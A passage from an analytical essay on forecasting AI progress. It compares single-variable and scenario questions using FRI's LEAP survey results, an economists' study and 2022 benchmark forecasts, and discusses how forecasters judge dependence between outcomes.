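Neither outcome implies the other. An excellent AI that fails in a few occupations could make the rapid scenario the best match without counting as AGI. AGI with no useful robots might lead some panelists to choose the moderate scenario. A footnote in FRI's summary gives a second definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is much harder than beating the 90th percentile, and readers can't be sure which definition the 2050 forecast uses.

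FRI also asked the panel when the rapid scenario would arrive, but didn't include the answers in its summary. Comparing each person's date for that scenario with their date for AGI would be a much better test than comparing group medians from different months.

The superforecasters' answers also show that a forecast of one outcome may reveal little about a forecast of a whole scenario. They expected 8-hour tasks two years earlier than the experts did, but in February they had given the rapid scenario a lower median probability, 15% against 20%. Physical work may explain some of the difference, since a forecaster could be optimistic about software but pessimistic about machines in the physical world. In 2025, the median superforecaster expected driverless cars to provide 8% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median expert expected 20%.

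In the same wave, FRI repeated its question about AI's effect on society by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to the top two levels, which compare AI to agriculture or the rise of humans. Their median forecast for AGI by 2039 was lower, at 20%. Experts may think AI could transform society without meeting a strict definition of AGI, but the gap may also arise because a few high answers raise an average more than a median.

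### The same scenarios in two surveys

Karger and colleagues compared their study of economists with the February 2026 LEAP wave, which used the same three scenarios. The table shows median answers.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Growth in 2030, unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Economists' study** | | | | |
| Economists | 39.9% | 50% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Superforecasters | 40.5% | 46% | 10% | 2.5% |
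| General public | 30% | 45% | 19% | 2.4% |
| **LEAP** | | | | |
| Economists | 25% | 50% | 20% | 2.5% |
| Superforecasters | 26% | 54% | 15% | 2.5% |
| General public | 28% | 49% | 20% | 2.5% |
| Computer scientists | 25% | 51.4% | 15% | 3.0% |

Economists in LEAP gave the rapid scenario twice the probability that economists in the other study did, but both groups forecast the same growth. These results are fairly consistent, because raising the probability of rapid progress by ten percentage points should add only about 0.1 percentage points to economists' growth forecasts.

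The change in the scenario answers is harder to explain. Karger and colleagues suggest that it reflects differences in who took part and when, since LEAP collected its answers at the end of the period covered by the economists' study. The wording of the question may also matter. If LEAP kept its 2025 question about vote shares, the economists' study should have drawn more extreme answers. The economists' answers were more spread out, with the middle half of their probabilities for slow progress running from 17.4% to 60%, compared with 15% to 40% in LEAP.

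Within LEAP, every group gave similar answers to the scenario question, even groups that disagree on other questions. The median expert and the median member of the public both gave rapid progress a 20% chance. But in 2025 the experts had expected AI to assist 18% of work hours in 2030 and the public only 10%, and their forecasts for FrontierMath were 75% and 50%. Perhaps the two groups agree about AI's general abilities but disagree about mathematics and office work. Or people who face three ordered options and a lot of text may tend to put about half their probability on the middle one and split the rest. Giving some respondents four or five scenarios would test the second explanation, because the middle option would then describe a different world.

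### What separate answers hide

LEAP's computer scientists forecast growth of 3.0% in 2030, half a percentage point above the economists' forecast. The main difference between the groups is how much they expect rapid AI progress to affect growth. Under the rapid scenario, the computer scientists forecast growth of 5.0% and the economists 3.0%. The computer scientists also considered that scenario less likely, giving it a probability of 15% against the economists' 20%. A reader who saw only the overall growth forecasts might wrongly conclude that the computer scientists expect faster progress in AI.

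Analysts sometimes look for links between outcomes by checking whether the same people give high answers to several single-variable questions. In forecasts for 2025, Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But a correlation between people's answers doesn't show that they believe the outcomes are linked.

Suppose an optimist gives both A and B a 60% chance, a pessimist gives both 20%, and each thinks the two outcomes are independent. The optimist then gives the pair 36% and the pessimist gives it 4%, for an average of 20%. Multiplying the group's average probabilities instead gives 0.40 × 0.40 = 16%. A and B are dependent in the averaged forecast, although both forecasters think they are independent, because learning that A happened would be a reason to trust the optimist about B. Conversely, if everyone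 gave the same probabilities for A and B and thought that the two always happen together, their answers would show no correlation between A and B. Organisers who want to know whether forecasters think two outcomes are linked have to ask them directly.

### The record so far

In 2022, FRI ran a tournament in which superforecasters and experts made single-variable forecasts of AI's scores on several benchmarks, including MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results.

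| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts did better on all three benchmarks, giving each result at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. But both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, and gave every result less than a 50% chance. Three benchmarks are too few to rank the groups with confidence, especially since the same advances in language models raised all three scores.

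We also can't tell from the marginal probabilities how surprised the superforecasters should have been by the three results together. If they thought the scores would rise together, they could have given the combination a probability as high as 7.2%. If they thought the benchmarks were independent, they gave it 0.13% and made a serious error about dependence as well as about speed. Nobody asked them for the joint probability, so we don't know whether they made that error.

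Some of LEAP's forecasts may also have been too low. The median expert expected a score of 75% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by 2030. GPT-6 Astra's score on the harder fourth tier suggests that AI has passed this level four years early, though FRI will use the original version of the test. On 8 May 2026, while the survey on task lengths was still open, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the experts' and superforecasters' medians.

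No comparable record exists for scenario questions about AI. FRI's panel won't vote until December 2030, Foretell scored forecasts of its metrics but not of its scenarios, and the grading of AI 2027 measured the pace of progress instead of scoring probabilities. So there is no direct evidence on whether people forecast scenarios better or worse than single variables. Good results on benchmark questions wouldn't settle this, because scenario forecasts also require forecasters to combine outcomes and predict how others will classify them.

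Organisers could build a record sooner by writing scenarios for the end of the following year. Twenty such questions on different subjects, with published matching rules, would produce twenty results in a fifth of the time FRI's question needs to produce one.

### Choosing between them

The better kind of forecast depends on the decision. Suppose a finance ministry would have to spend $10 billion on power lines if AI's electricity use surges, and $10 billion on benefits if AI eliminates many jobs. Each outcome has a 20% chance. The expected cost is $4 billion whether or not the two are linked, so single-variable forecasts are enough to budget for the average cost. But to decide how large a reserve to keep, the ministry needs to know the chance of having to spend the full $20 billion, which could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. It could get that figure from a scenario in which both outcomes happen,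 provided that forecasters gave the scenario a probability.

A set of single-variable questions about one mechanism is a useful compromise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a wave of LEAP on the idea that AI-driven improvements in AI could cause an explosion in its capabilities. The questions were about AI research, technology companies' valuations and hiring, and the construction of very large computing facilities. Many such questions can have clear results, but organisers would still need conditional questions to learn how forecasters think the answers are connected.

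| | Single-variable forecasts | Scenario forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| **Clarity of resolution** | High if a published figure gives the answer, but low for outcomes such as AGI that need a vote | Low under a "best match" rule, and higher with measurable thresholds |
| **Information on dependence** | None, unless organisers also ask conditional questions | Some, but only for the combinations that the scenarios describe |
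| **Number of scored results** | A few for AI, including the three benchmarks from the 2022 tournament | None for AI so far |
| **Vulnerability to wording** | Definitions and starting levels can change the answers | Vivid details, the number of options and the matching rule can change them too |
| **Usefulness for plans** | Best when a plan depends on one quantity, such as electricity demand | Best when a plan must cope with several changes at once |
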